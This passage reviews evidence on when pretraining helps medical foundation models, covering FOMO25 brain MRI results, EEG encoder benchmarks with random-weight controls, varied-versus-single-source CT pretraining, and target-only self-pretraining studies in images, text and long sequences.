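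Both arguments can be right, because the first concerns how much the labelled examples differ from the test patients, and the second concerns how far the pretraining data are from the task.

### Labels from India, patients in Denmark

FOMO25, a public competition on brain MRI, tested models on patients from a different country than the labelled examples (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic*). In the main track, teams pretrained on 60,529 scans of 11,187 people, which the organisers had gathered from 16 public sources. The teams then fine-tuned on small labelled sets from India or the United States, and the organisers tested the models on scans from several Danish hospitals. The tasks were to detect an infarct (tissue killed by a blocked blood vessel), outline a meningioma (a tumour of the membranes around the brain) and estimate the person's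 age.

For each task, the organisers also trained two supervised baselines without pretraining. One was trained on the same foreign scans as the teams' models, and the other on the competition's Danish validation set, which had labelled scans from the same kind of patients as the test set. The gains below are for the best main-track model on each task. Dice measures the overlap between the model's outline and the expert's, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

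| Task | Foreign labelled cases | Danish labelled cases | Gain over foreign-trained baseline | Gain over Danish-trained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infarct (AUROC points) | 21, India | 80 | 20.99 | 10.51 |
| Meningioma (Dice points) | 23, India | 25 | 17.20 | 1.75 |
| Age (years less error) | 200, USA | 200 | 5.83 | 2.09 |

The Danish training set is notably larger than the foreign one only for infarcts, not for all three tasks as Munk and colleagues suggest. On the other two tasks the sizes are nearly equal, so the difference between the two gains (15.5 Dice points and 3.7 years) is roughly how much local labels help a supervised model. For infarcts, the 10.5-point difference also includes the benefit of almost four times as many cases.

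The pretrained model learned from Indian labels in both comparisons, so 17.20 and 1.75 are not the gains from pretraining with and without a shift between countries. Measuring the gain without a shift would require comparing a pretrained model fine-tuned on the 25 Danish cases with the supervised model trained on the same 25, and the competition didn't include that pretrained model. The 1.75 shows that pretraining plus 23 Indian cases did about as well as 25 Danish cases without pretraining. That is useful to a hospital with no labels of its own, but it doesn't establish whether pretraining helps more under a shift.

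The gains over the foreign-trained baseline can't be attributed to pretraining alone either. Each gain comes from the best of ten entries, picked on the test set, and the teams' models also differed from the baseline in architecture and tuning, and often combined several networks. Nobody trained a winning architecture from random weights. Judging by the published scores, seven of the ten main-track models beat the foreign-trained baseline on infarcts and eight on age, but only four on meningiomas. The team that came first on infarcts made larger errors on age than the baseline.

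The age task also shows how much a difference in label proportions can matter. The American training cases averaged 62 years and the Danish test cases 49. If the Danish ages follow a bell curve, always guessing 62 would give an average error of about 17.4 years, and always guessing the average age of the Danish training cases would give about 13.7. The two supervised baselines had average errors of about 16.8 and 13.1 years, so they had learned little beyond the typical age in their training data. Much of the benefit of Danish labels here therefore came from showing how old the patients were. The best pretrained model, with an average error of 11 years, got some information about age from the scans.

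### Seizures in Boston, dementia in Seoul

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) examines the gap between the pretraining data and the task. The study trained small classifiers on the frozen outputs of LaBraM, EEGMamba, CBraMod, REVE and BIOT. Its main test used CAUEEG, a collection from a hospital in Seoul that appears in none of the five models' published lists of pretraining data. The task was to sort 1,187 recordings into normal, mild cognitive impairment and dementia. All five encoders, with AUROCs from 0.527 to 0.677, scored below a classifier that used simple hand-computed features, such as the strength of each brain rhythm, which reached 0.734.

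For some tasks, Zare also ran frozen copies of the encoders with random weights. The table gives AUROCs, with the strongest hand-computed comparison for each task.

| Task | Encoder | Pretrained | Random weights | Gain (points) | Hand-computed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or not, 23 children in Boston | REVE | 0.793 | 0.691 | 10.2 | 0.739 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | REVE | 0.767 | 0.574 | 19.3 | 0.671 |
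| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.633 | 5.4 | 0.671 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.1 | 0.835 |
| Normal, mild impairment or dementia, Seoul | REVE | 0.570 | 0.667 | −9.7 | 0.736 |

On the Seoul recordings, randomly initialized REVE beat pretrained REVE by 9 to 10 points in all three repetitions. This seems to clearly support the view that pretraining can be useless or even harmful when the new data differ greatly from the pretraining data. REVE is unlikely to have had too little pretraining data, since its developers used more than 60,000 hours of recordings from 92 datasets.

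Input scaling may also explain the result. Zare standardised the Boston recordings and the recordings for the two Alzheimer's tasks, so that their values had a typical size of about one, but left the Seoul recordings in volts. Scalp EEG is usually some tens of microvolts, so the Seoul values were tens of thousands of times smaller. Lu and colleagues list standardised input as the normal format for REVE. If nothing inside the network corrected for this, pretrained REVE received signals unlike any in its pretraining, for a reason unrelated to Korea or dementia. Repeating the comparison with standardised Seoul recordings would be an easy way to settle this.

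Seizure detection is the better evidence that pretraining helps on new people. Each test used a child whose recordings the classifier hadn't trained on, REVE's published pretraining list doesn't include the Boston dataset, and a random projection of the raw signal scored 0.505, about chance. Pretraining still helped even though the study gave REVE wrong positions for 12 of the 18 channels. Each channel is the difference between two electrodes, and those 12 positions matched neither electrode.

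REVE's lead over hand-computed features is less certain. It was 5.4 points on the seizure task, with an interval from −0.4 to 11.2. Standardising had also removed the signal's absolute size, which tends to rise in a seizure, so the features could not include it. The lead was 9.6 points for distinguishing Alzheimer's from frontotemporal dementia, with an interval from −3.2 to 23.4. Zare concludes that no task met all the conditions for crediting a lead to pretraining.

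The Seoul recordings aren't labeled by patient, so some patients may appear in both the training and test sets. On 172 test recordings without that overlap, the hand-computed features still beat REVE, 0.717 to 0.565, but their lead was about five points smaller than on the full test set.

### Recognising where a recording came from

Zare then trained a classifier on each encoder's frozen outputs to tell whether a recording came from Seoul or from the 88-person Western dataset used for the two Alzheimer's tasks. The classifier separated the two datasets perfectly with all five encoders (AUROC 1.000). The score fell to chance when Zare shuffled the dataset labels, and it stayed at 1.000 when the Seoul recordings were cut to 88 to match the Western dataset.

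Some of this separation is trivial, since one dataset was in volts and the other wasn't. But after Zare limited both to the same frequency range and standardised every segment, REVE still scored 0.999 at telling them apart. It also perfectly separated the Western dataset from a third one, recorded in the United States.

Such information can mislead a classifier when a developer pools data from several hospitals. Suppose 90% of the recordings from hospital A and 10% of those from hospital B come from people with dementia, and each hospital supplies half of the data. A classifier that recognises only the hospital will be 90% accurate, but that won't help it at hospital C. Testing on held-out patients from A and B won't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works for them too.

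The test doesn't show that pretraining causes this, because it didn't include an encoder with random weights, which would probably also separate the datasets. It also doesn't show which difference the classifier used, since the datasets differ in device, processing, country and diagnoses. Isolating the effect of the device would require recording the same people on two devices.

### Does varied pretraining data help?

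Most comparisons of pretraining data change the amount and the variety together. *A computationally frugal open-source foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (McConnell, Vasudev and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It describes TANGERINE, a lung CT model with about 312 million parameters, pretrained by masked reconstruction on 98,588 scans from 28 sources in eight countries. One source, the London screening study SUMMIT, supplied 12.3% of the scans.

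McConnell and colleagues pretrained one version on about 12,100 scans from SUMMIT alone and another on a 10% sample of the whole collection, about 9,900 scans. The mixed sample was slightly smaller but far more varied. After fine-tuning, the mixed version was better at detecting bronchiectasis (widened airways) in SUMMIT's own patients, where the SUMMIT-only version should have had the advantage. If the mixed sample drew on each source in proportion to its size, it included only about 1,200 SUMMIT scans, a tenth as many as the SUMMIT-only version used.

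The mixed version also did better on CT-RATE, a Turkish dataset with 18 kinds of finding, possibly because it was pretrained on thousands of CT-RATE scans and the SUMMIT version on none. CT-RATE supplied 47% of the pretraining collection. The two versions mostly performed alike on datasets that neither was pretrained on. However, the mixed version did better on RadChest, a collection from Duke University in the United States, both at detecting cancer and on average over the other findings.

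The evidence that variety helps is positive but modest. It also rests on one pretraining run of each version, since the five seeds used in the significance tests varied only the fine-tuning. Reducing the pretraining data from 100% to 40%, and then to 10%, tended to lower the scores each time.

In EEG, Lu and colleagues tested whether models pretrained on more datasets do better. For each of the 58 tasks, they ranked the ten models by frozen score and calculated the rank correlation between a model's position and its number of pretraining datasets. A correlation of −1 would mean that more datasets always went with a better position, and 0 would mean no relation. The median was −0.27 (p ≈ 10⁻⁷). The correlations with hours of data and number of people were weaker.

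The evidence is weaker than the tiny p-value suggests. The association holds across the 58 tasks, but it is based on only ten models, and an eleventh could change it. The ten also differ in much besides their data. CBraMod, FEMBA, Neuro-GPT and BENDR all pretrained on the same collection from Temple University Hospital, so variety in the pretraining data can't explain the gaps between them. CBraMod ranked second overall, while BENDR performed at chance on many tasks. In distinguishing between Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia and healthy people, CBraMod scored 0.582 and BENDR 0.333. The year of publication had the strongest correlation of all, which suggests that newer models are better for several reasons at once.

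The number of datasets is also a crude measure of variety. BrainOmni, which ranked first, pretrained on 22 datasets with about 6,550 people, while the Temple collection counts as one dataset but has almost 15,000 patients. BrainOmni's data cover more laboratories and equipment, and the Temple data probably cover more illnesses. After full fine-tuning, CBraMod ranked first and FEMBA third, so a single large hospital collection can be enough when the encoder is also trained on the labels.

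### Changing size and variety separately

Larger datasets are usually more varied. A laboratory records a few people on one machine, while a collection of 100,000 recordings needs many patients and often many sites. Whether subsampling a large dataset separates size from variety depends on what is sampled. A random 2% of TUAB's segments would still include nearly every patient, so the amount of data would fall while the variety barely changed. Taking 2% of the patients would reduce both.

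Imagine a study that measures a pretraining gain of 3 points with 1,000 labelled recordings from one hospital, and a gain of 8 points with 10,000 recordings from ten hospitals. The extra 5 points could come from size or from variety. Two more experiments are needed, one with 1,000 recordings from ten hospitals and one with 10,000 from a single hospital. If their gains are 3 and 8, size explains the difference. If they are 8 and 3, variety does. Other results would mean that both matter or that the effect of one depends on the other, which a researcher can measure as

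interaction = [gain(10,000, ten) − gain(10,000, one)] − [gain(1,000, ten) − gain(1,000, one)]

An interaction of zero means that variety changes the gain equally at both sizes. Each of the four gains needs a pretrained network and a matched control trained from random weights, so one round requires eight networks. The class proportions must stay the same in all four datasets so that adding hospitals doesn't also change the mix of diagnoses. The test set should include patients from hospitals that supplied labels and from hospitals that didn't, since variety in the training data may help only with the latter. The study also has to repeat the round with different hospitals, because a poor result from a single "uniform" hospital might only reflect that hospital.

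None of the studies described here varies both the size and the variety of the data in this way while keeping a matched control. Kommineni and colleagues came closest with labelled data, but they compared a foundation model with EEGNet and stopped at four people. FOMO25 changed the country the labels came from on two tasks while keeping the size of the labelled set nearly constant, but without the pretrained model needed to complete the comparison.

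McConnell and colleagues already have half of the models this comparison needs, the TANGERINE versions pretrained on 10% and 40% of their mixed-source scans. CT-RATE comes from a single hospital group in Istanbul and has 46,330 scans, slightly more than the 40% sample. Pretraining on all of it, and again on about 10,000 of its scans, would provide single-source versions at both sizes. The full TANGERINE run took about 25 days on four graphics processors, so the two extra runs should take about two weeks on the same machines.

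## Would pretraining on the task's own data do as well?

Target-only pretraining tests whether outside data is necessary. It pretrains a network on the task's own training data without the labels, then fine-tunes it on the same data with the labels.

Pretraining on outside data can bring in knowledge that the task's data lack, such as what seizures look like in hundreds of other patients. It can also give supervised training a better starting point than random weights. Pretraining only on the task's own data removes the first benefit and keeps the second. But a gain over training from scratch doesn't prove that the better starting point is the whole reason, because the unlabelled stage can also pick up features of the task's data that training on the labels alone would have missed.

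### Images and text

El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues (2021) tested this on images in *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?* They pretrained Transformers by masked reconstruction, either on ImageNet or on the target dataset alone, and then fine-tuned them. Small datasets need many more passes to get a comparable number of weight updates, so the researchers made 5,000 passes over 8,144 photographs of cars, compared with 300 over ImageNet. Pretraining on the target dataset alone therefore reduces the data needed more than it reduces the computation.

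The amount of pretraining data needed depended heavily on the objective. When pretrained on 1% of ImageNet for the same number of updates, BEiT, an existing masked reconstruction method, scored 74.1% on a species-recognition task, against 75.2% with all of ImageNet. DINO, which trains a network to give matching features to different views of one image, fell from 78.4% to 70.1%. SplitMask, the researchers' own reconstruction method, reached its peak with 5% of ImageNet. In EEG-Arena's experiment on pretraining hours, 30,000 hours of EEG clearly beat 600, with no sign of such an early plateau.

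For text, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*. They used the small, 14-million-parameter version of ELECTRA, a language model that learns to spot which words in a passage a second network has replaced. They pretrained a separate model on each of ten classification datasets, which hold between 27 megabytes and 1.4 gigabytes of text, and compared these models with the released ELECTRA, pretrained on about 13 gigabytes of Wikipedia and books. The models pretrained only on the task's own data did better on seven of the ten datasets. On average, they achieved 104% of the released model's gain over starting from random weights.

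They also pretrained models on random samples of Wikipedia, each cut to the size of a target dataset, to separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its content. On average, these models achieved about 85% of the released model's gain. Most of the benefit therefore required neither gigabytes of text nor text related to the task, though pretraining on the task's own text worked better than pretraining on the Wikipedia sample for eight of the ten datasets.

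For six tasks from the two studies, the table splits the gain from pretraining into the part from the task's own data and the part from outside data. The three networks in each row have the same architecture. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for questions about a passage, which use F1. The differences are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Task and amount of training data | Random weights | Own data only | Outside data | Own data add | Outside data add |
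|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models, 8,144 photographs | 36.9 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 55.8 | 1.2 |
| Plant and animal species, 437,513 photographs | 59.6 | 72.4 | 71.6 | 12.8 | −0.8 |
| News topics, 27 MB | 91.8 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, 65 MB | 65.5 | 78.4 | 82.3 | 12.9 | 3.9 |
| Questions about a passage, 19 MB | 15.8 | 63.0 | 76.0 | 47.2 | 13.0 |
| Choosing the next sentence, 22 MB | 28.0 | 45.2 | 70.4 | 17.2 | 25.2 |

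The last row is for RoBERTa, a 110-million-parameter language model that learns by filling in hidden words. It is the only row where pretraining on outside data helps more than pretraining on the task's own data. The task requires common sense about everyday events, and 22 megabytes of text can cover little of that. The small amount of data doesn't explain the shortfall by itself, because the 27 megabytes of news text were among the most successful cases.

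As in EEG, some of the large gains reflect a weak control. On clip-art images, El-Nouby and colleagues' Transformer reached 41.9% from random weights and 79.3% after pretraining on the target data alone, a gain of 37.4 points. But a smaller convolutional network that used only the target data had reached 63.9% in an earlier study with a different training set-up, and the pretrained Transformer beat that result by 15.4 points.

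Small margins between the own-data and outside-data columns mean little. Krishna and colleagues split some datasets at random into halves, pretrained a model on each half, and fine-tuned it on either one. On a duplicate-question task, models pretrained on the first half scored about 84.5% and those pretrained on the second about 88.6%, whichever half they were fine-tuned on. The two random halves thus gave results four points apart, while on the full dataset the target-only model had beaten the released one by 0.3. The same experiment shows that a network doesn't have to pretrain on the examples it is later fine-tuned on, because other examples from the same source worked as well.

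### Long sequences

In the next study, *Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023), the gain from pretraining shrinks as the baseline improves. The study used the Long Range Arena, a benchmark of six classification tasks on long sequences, such as photographs unrolled into a single row of pixels and film reviews read letter by letter. Researchers had designed new architectures partly because Transformers trained from scratch had done poorly on this benchmark.

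With the original model sizes, target-only pretraining raised the Transformers' average accuracy from 53.7% to 81.3%. But those models were small and dated. Larger Transformers with a better way of encoding position reached 74.3% from scratch and 86.2% after target-only pretraining, so the gain fell from about 28 points to 12. S4, an architecture designed for long sequences, reached 86.1% from scratch and 86.8% after target-only pretraining. Pretraining therefore brought the larger Transformers to about the accuracy that S4 got from its hand-designed architecture.

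The extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Amos and colleagues fixed the total number of passes through the data and used a fifth of them for unlabelled pretraining. The Transformer still improved from 75.0% to 84.5% on photographs and from 79.1% to 90.2% on reviews. Under the same rule, S4 lost 0.7 points on photographs and gained 2.0 on reviews.

The network also doesn't always need to learn about the content to benefit from pretraining. One task is to compute nested operations on lists of digits, such as taking the largest or the median. The digits are random, so a network can rarely infer a hidden one from its surroundings, yet pretraining raised accuracy from 36.4% to 59.8%. The network can't have learned mainly how to guess digits.

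### Why labels alone can fail to train a Transformer

Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, repeated the experiments on five of the six tasks, found similar gains and looked for the cause. They traced much of it to attention, the part of a Transformer that lets positions in a sequence exchange information. Each position i has a query and each position j has a key, and the better the two match, the higher the score sᵢⱼ. The scores become weights that add up to one, and each position's output is a weighted average of the inputs x:

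aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ

With random starting weights, the attention scores are nearly equal, so every position attends to all the others about equally. Coser and colleagues froze attention in this state and trained the rest of the network on labels. Accuracy did not fall on four of the five tasks, and on photographs it rose slightly, from 50.3% to 53.5%. Training on labels had therefore made hardly any use of attention in those four tasks. On the fifth, Pathfinder, where the network has to decide whether a line connects two points in a drawing, accuracy fell from 67.2% to chance.

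They then copied only some of the pretrained weights into an otherwise random network. In a one-layer network on photographs, training from scratch gave 48.6% and copying all the pretrained weights gave 60.3%. Copying only the weights that produce queries and keys gave 60.7%, while copying only the other weights gave 50.2%. Deeper networks also needed the pretrained embedding and normalisation weights around the attention layers to get close to the full gain.

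Training on labels can fail to teach a model a useful attention pattern. Suppose a sequence has four positions and the classifier reads the average of their outputs. If attention is uniform, each output is the average of the four inputs, so the classifier reads that average. If each position attends only to itself, the outputs are the four inputs, and their average is the same. The label loss is therefore identical, and training on labels does not favor either pattern.

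Coser and colleagues prove a general version for a simplified model in which the scores don't depend on the input. Take any change Δ in the scores that leaves the total attention each position receives unchanged. Starting from uniform attention, the slope of the label loss in that direction is exactly zero. The slope of the reconstruction loss is

−(1/L²) Σᵢⱼ Δ̄ᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

where L is the length of the sequence, Δ̄ is Δ with the average of each row subtracted, and Cᵢⱼ measures how strongly the inputs at positions i and j vary together. Reconstruction error therefore falls as soon as attention shifts towards related positions. In photographs and most signals, those are largely the neighbours, and the pretrained networks did learn to attend mostly to nearby positions.

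The proof covers a simplified network at the start of training. Real Transformers have other layers that can break the tie, and a classifier that uses something other than the average might avoid the problem. Building in a preference for neighbours by hand gives a partial check. It raised from-scratch accuracy on photographs from 50.1% to as much as 59.6%, compared with 72.2% after target-only pretraining, but it didn't help on Pathfinder, where the line may run across the whole drawing.

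The two long-sequence studies disagree about what the unlabelled stage fixes. Amos and colleagues credit better generalisation, because most of their from-scratch networks had fitted the training data almost perfectly. Coser and colleagues credit easier optimisation, because theirs had not, and because pretraining on a different task's data also helped. Their figures for the deepest networks support some of each:

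| Unlabelled stage | Photographs: training accuracy | Photographs: held-out accuracy | Pathfinder: training accuracy | Pathfinder: held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 50% | 83% | 67% |
| The other task's data | 97% | 57% | 91% | 68% |
| The task's own data | 96% | 72% | 97% | 85% |

On photographs, pretraining on line drawings helped the network fit the training data as much as pretraining on photographs did, but it produced only a third of the gain on new images. On Pathfinder, it produced almost none of the gain. A better starting point alone can't explain most of the improvement on new examples, so the network must also have learned something specific to the task's data. These are single runs, and each score is the best reached on the held-out data during training, which inflates all the scores.

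### What a from-scratch control leaves out

When pretraining on the task's own data helps, a fine-tuned model's gain over a control trained on labels directly from random weights overstates the value of the outside recordings. This caveat applies to the matched comparisons in *Beyond Accuracy*, EEG-Arena and the muscle-signal benchmark, none of which reported a control pretrained only on the task's own data.

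In DNA models, the measured gain from pretraining can depend heavily on the baseline. Mupparapu and colleagues pretrained a 30-layer convolutional network on 4,780 sequences from a gene-finding task, in which the model labels every letter as part of a gene's coding stretches, the gaps between them and so on. After fine-tuning, the network reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.50, compared with 0.38 for one trained from scratch. The from-scratch network stopped improving after about 13 of 50 passes through the data, so more training would not have closed the gap. But an earlier benchmark had reached 0.46 with a similar network and no pretraining. Measured against that result, the gain would be 0.04 instead of 0.12.

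Adding an output layer that models which labels can follow each other raised the score from 0.50 to 0.64, a slightly larger gain than pretraining gave. The best model pretrained on whole genomes scored 0.68. Genome-scale pretraining therefore appears to add 0.30 over the plain network trained from scratch and 0.04 over the best model that used only the task's data. Neither figure isolates the effect of pretraining, because the genome models lacked the output layer and their scores come from the earlier benchmark, which may have trained them differently. Augustus, a long-established gene-finding program, scored 0.80.

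The researchers reused the same pretrained network for three other tasks, so those tests don't strictly measure pretraining on a task's own data. Pretraining made almost no difference on two of them. On the third, predicting chemical marks called methylation, it raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94, and the pretrained network trained on 25% of the labels beat the network trained from scratch on all of them.

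The same caution applies when comparing architectures, as with the narrowed gap between Transformers and S4. *No Clear Winner at Small Scale* (2025) compared small genome models under one fixed training pipeline and considered both outside data and self-pretraining. It found that two newer designs, Mamba and Hyena, had no advantage over Transformers.

For EEG, the fair supervised baseline would be the best network that uses only the task's recordings, with or without an unlabelled pretraining stage, whichever does better on validation data. A large Transformer probably needs that stage, but EEGNet may not, since S4's small gains suggest that networks with useful structure built in have less to learn from reconstruction. The extra computation is modest for a small dataset. Amos and colleagues' recipe of 200 unlabelled passes and 100 labelled ones triples the training time, but Coser and colleagues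 got nearly the full gain on two tasks with only 10 unlabelled passes.

### Where the task's own data fall short

Pretraining on the task's own data is most likely to fail when the dataset is small, though the evidence is mixed. In EEG-FM-Audit, all four foundation models did worse on the nine-person dataset when pretrained on it alone. El-Nouby and colleagues saw overfitting when they pretrained for very long on the car photographs, and BEiT became numerically unstable on two other small datasets. Hiding 75% of each image and using stronger distortions prevented early overfitting.

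In other experiments, target-only pretraining helped with very little data. Amos and colleagues cut two datasets to as little as 0.5%, or about 225 photographs and 125 reviews, and S4's relative gain over training from scratch grew to as much as 30% on the smaller subsets. Coser and colleagues found average gains of 0.5 to 5 points on four small datasets of hand movements and heart recordings. These results compare target-only pretraining with no pretraining, whereas the EEG result compares it with pretraining on thousands of hours of outside recordings. Target-only pretraining can therefore improve on training from scratch and still do much worse than pretraining on outside data.

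LaBraM and NeuroLM, which must learn a codebook of signal codes, needed the outside recordings even on the large hospital datasets. Learning a codebook is harder on a small dataset. The nine-person dataset has 6,400 two-second training trials on three electrodes, or roughly 38,400 one-second patches, which is an average of fewer than five per code for a codebook of 8,192 codes.

Image models suggest a way around this, because the codes may not need to be learned. BEiT originally took its codes from a network pretrained on a very large image collection. El-Nouby and colleagues replaced that network with 8,192 random vectors eᵢ and gave each patch x the code of the vector it resembled most:

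code(x) = the i for which x · eᵢ is largest

After pretraining on ImageNet, accuracy on the species task was 75.2% with either kind of code. The models pretrained only on the target data also used the random codes. EEG is noisier than photographs, so a random codebook might waste many codes on noise. Trying one in LaBraM would still test whether the codebook or another part of the model needs the outside recordings.

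### Mixing the two sources

Specialised pretraining, a 2026 method for language models, mixes specialised text into general pretraining as 1% to 5% of the total, repeats it many times and then fine-tunes on it as usual. With 200 billion tokens of pretraining and 300 million tokens of specialised text, a 5% share means about 33 repetitions. A model trained only on the specialised text would soon overfit, but mixing in general text slows the overfitting.

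In tests on chemistry, musical notation and mathematical proofs, a one-billion-parameter model trained this way had a 0.8% to 2.0% lower final loss on new specialised text than one trained on such text only during fine-tuning. Those differences are small, but ordinary pretraining needed 1.4 to 1.75 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. The gain was largest for music, which is least like web text, and it grew with model size.

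The method has the same weakness as target-only pretraining. With only 3 million tokens of music, long pretraining repeated the music so often that the advantage could become a disadvantage. With 30 million, adding the music only in the last tenth of pretraining worked better. The nine-person EEG dataset has about three and a half hours of training trials, so a developer who mixed them into a large EEG collection would probably also have to add them late and repeat them sparingly.

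## Why do some tasks gain little from pretraining?

Pretraining on recordings that better match a task may not be enough to make it work. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues pretrained one network on 615 hours of motor-imagery EEG and an identical one on about 23,000 hours of hospital EEG. On motor imagery, the network pretrained on motor-imagery recordings gained less from pretraining than the one pretrained on hospital recordings.

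### Gains by task

They paired each of 23 published encoder configurations with a copy that had random weights, froze both, and trained the same small classifier on their outputs. Each of the 34 datasets supplied at most 6,000 four-second windows, and nobody in a test set appeared in training. They also trained EEGNet from scratch on the same windows, as a reference for how much a network can learn from them. The table shows the five main kinds of task, which cover 27 of the datasets. Scores are Cohen's κ, and gains are calculated from unrounded scores. The last column shows how far pretraining moved the encoder's score from that of its random copy towards EEGNet's.

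| Task | Datasets | Random weights | Pretrained | Gain | 95% interval | Distance to EEGNet covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep staging | 3 | 0.269 | 0.431 | 0.162 | 0.094 to 0.281 | 63% |
| Clinical | 6 | 0.258 | 0.363 | 0.105 | 0.051 to 0.171 | 63% |
| SSVEP | 5 | 0.120 | 0.175 | 0.055 | −0.0003 to 0.118 | 16% |
| Motor imagery | 7 | 0.075 | 0.104 | 0.029 | −0.007 to 0.069 | 9% |
| ERPs | 6 | 0.018 | 0.015 | −0.002 | −0.015 to 0.012 | −1% |

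The average gain from pretraining across the five kinds of task is 0.070, but only the sleep and clinical gains are clearly above zero. Of the 19 encoders tested on all five, 16 gained more on sleep and clinical tasks than on motor imagery and ERPs. The gains on motor imagery and ERPs were small even though the encoders had room to improve. EEGNet reached 0.41 on motor imagery and 0.26 on ERPs, far above the pretrained encoders.

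The effect of pretraining varies widely between encoders, which the averages don't show. On one SSVEP dataset, CBraMod's score rose from 0.063 with random weights to 0.674 with pretrained ones, while BIOT's fell from 0.866 to 0.645. Randomly initialized BIOT also outscored pretrained REVE, which reached 0.816.

Gains could also be small because the test signals differ from those each encoder saw in pretraining. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues gave every encoder the same input, filtered to 0.5–45 Hz and standardised within each window, although several had been pretrained on a wider frequency range or on signals that kept their absolute amplitude. They repeated the motor-imagery and ERP tests with the wider range, with amplitude differences kept, and with both. No average gain changed by more than 0.01.

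### What classical features already provide

The classical features in the study by Maye-Lasserre and colleagues fall into three groups:

- The power spectrum gives the strength of each frequency at each electrode.
- The covariance measures how strongly the signals at two electrodes vary together. They computed it in six frequency bands, for the whole window, its halves and its quarters, so it also contains some coarse timing.
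- The coherency measures how consistently two electrodes share a rhythm, and whether one runs ahead of the other.

If xᵢ(t) is the signal at electrode i, Xᵢ(f) its component at frequency f, and T the number of samples, the basic quantities are

powerᵢ(f) = |Xᵢ(f)|²

covarianceᵢⱼ = (1/T) Σₜ xᵢ(t) xⱼ(t)

coherencyᵢⱼ(f) = Sᵢⱼ(f) / √(Sᵢᵢ(f) Sⱼⱼ(f))

Here Sᵢⱼ(f) is the cross-spectrum, the average of Xᵢ(f) times the complex conjugate of Xⱼ(f). With 19 electrodes, the three groups total 15,998 numbers per window.

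When the classifiers for both the pretrained and the random encoder also received these features, the average gain from pretraining fell from 0.070 to 0.002. The sleep gain fell from 0.162 to 0.007 and the clinical gain from 0.105 to 0.002. For all five kinds of task, the remaining gain passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.02. Adding the power spectrum alone cut the sleep and clinical gains to about 0.016. The classical features also raised the pretrained encoders' scores by 0.12 to 0.21 on all tasks except ERPs, so the encoders had captured only part of what the features contain.

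A remaining gain of zero can mean that the classical features already contain what the task needs, or that both the features and the pretrained encoder miss it. EEGNet's scores help to tell these cases apart. On the sleep dataset ISRUC, the features with a random encoder scored 0.591 and EEGNet scored 0.537. On TUAB, the scores were 0.568 and 0.532. Pretraining had little left to add on these two tasks, at least compared with EEGNet. On four-class motor imagery, however, the features with a random encoder scored 0.187 and EEGNet scored 0.440. On an ERP dataset, the scores were 0.004 and 0.341. For these last two tasks, the windows contain plenty of usable information that pretraining didn't extract.

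Other studies suggest why clinical tasks gain from pretraining. EEG has a broad background, called the aperiodic or 1/f component, whose power falls smoothly as frequency rises. Rhythms such as alpha stand out above it. *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG* (2026) flattened this background in the TUAB test recordings. BIOT's score dropped by 0.110, and LaBraM's and EEGPT's by 0.075 each, so these models still relied on the background after pretraining. The size of the drops should be interpreted cautiously, because even a sham version of the intervention reduced one public model's balanced accuracy from 0.781 to chance.

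Pretraining can help a model a lot on clinical tasks without making it better than simpler methods. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) quotes an earlier benchmark, AdaBrain-Bench, in which foundation models did about as well as traditional models on clinical monitoring, or worse. We would expect this if pretraining mostly recovers features that researchers can compute directly. *NeuroAtlas* (2026), a benchmark with 42 datasets and about 260,000 hours of EEG, also found that EEG foundation models didn't consistently outperform general time series models never pretrained on EEG.

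### Pretraining on altered signals

If pretrained encoders mainly learn spectra and relations between electrodes, recordings that keep only those properties should be enough for pretraining. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues tested this by pretraining the smaller version of REVE (12.7 million parameters) on real hospital EEG recordings and on four altered versions of those recordings. They excluded recordings from any test dataset.

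The main alteration is the phase scrambling described earlier. A wave's phase sets where its peaks fall in time, and the transformation rotates each frequency f by one random angle φ, the same at every electrode:

X̃ᵢ(f) = Xᵢ(f) e^(iφ)

Power stays the same because a rotation doesn't change a wave's strength. In the cross-spectrum of two electrodes, one component contributes e^(iφ), where i is the imaginary unit, and the other's conjugate contributes e^(−iφ). These factors cancel, so the relation between the electrodes stays exactly the same. But the rotation changes the timing of the response to a flash, which is a short bump in which waves of many frequencies peak together. After the rotation, their peaks fall at unrelated moments.

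A second version rotated every electrode independently, which preserves only each electrode's spectrum. A third replaced the EEG with random noise that matched its covariance between electrodes, and a fourth used noise that matched only each electrode's mean and variance.

They froze each pretrained encoder and tested it on real EEG from six datasets. Separately, they trained EEGNet from scratch on each altered version of the tasks' own recordings and tested it on the same version. The reconstruction score is 1 for perfectly restoring hidden real EEG and 0 for predicting zero everywhere.

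| Signals used for training | Reconstruction of real EEG | Frozen encoder on real EEG (κ) | EEGNet trained and tested on these signals (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real EEG | 0.657 | 0.347 | 0.523 |
| Spectra and cross-spectra kept | 0.648 | 0.349 | 0.373 |
| Spectra only | 0.053 | 0.283 | 0.284 |
| Covariance only | 0.570 | 0.262 | 0.118 |
| Mean and variance only | 0.000 | 0.154 | 0.000 |
| None (random weights) | not applicable | 0.146 | not applicable |

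Pretraining on scrambled EEG worked as well as pretraining on real EEG. The difference of 0.002 passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.02, which is a tenth of the gain from pretraining. Although the scrambled data contained no natural waveforms, the network pretrained on it restored hidden pieces of real EEG almost as well as the network pretrained only on real EEG.

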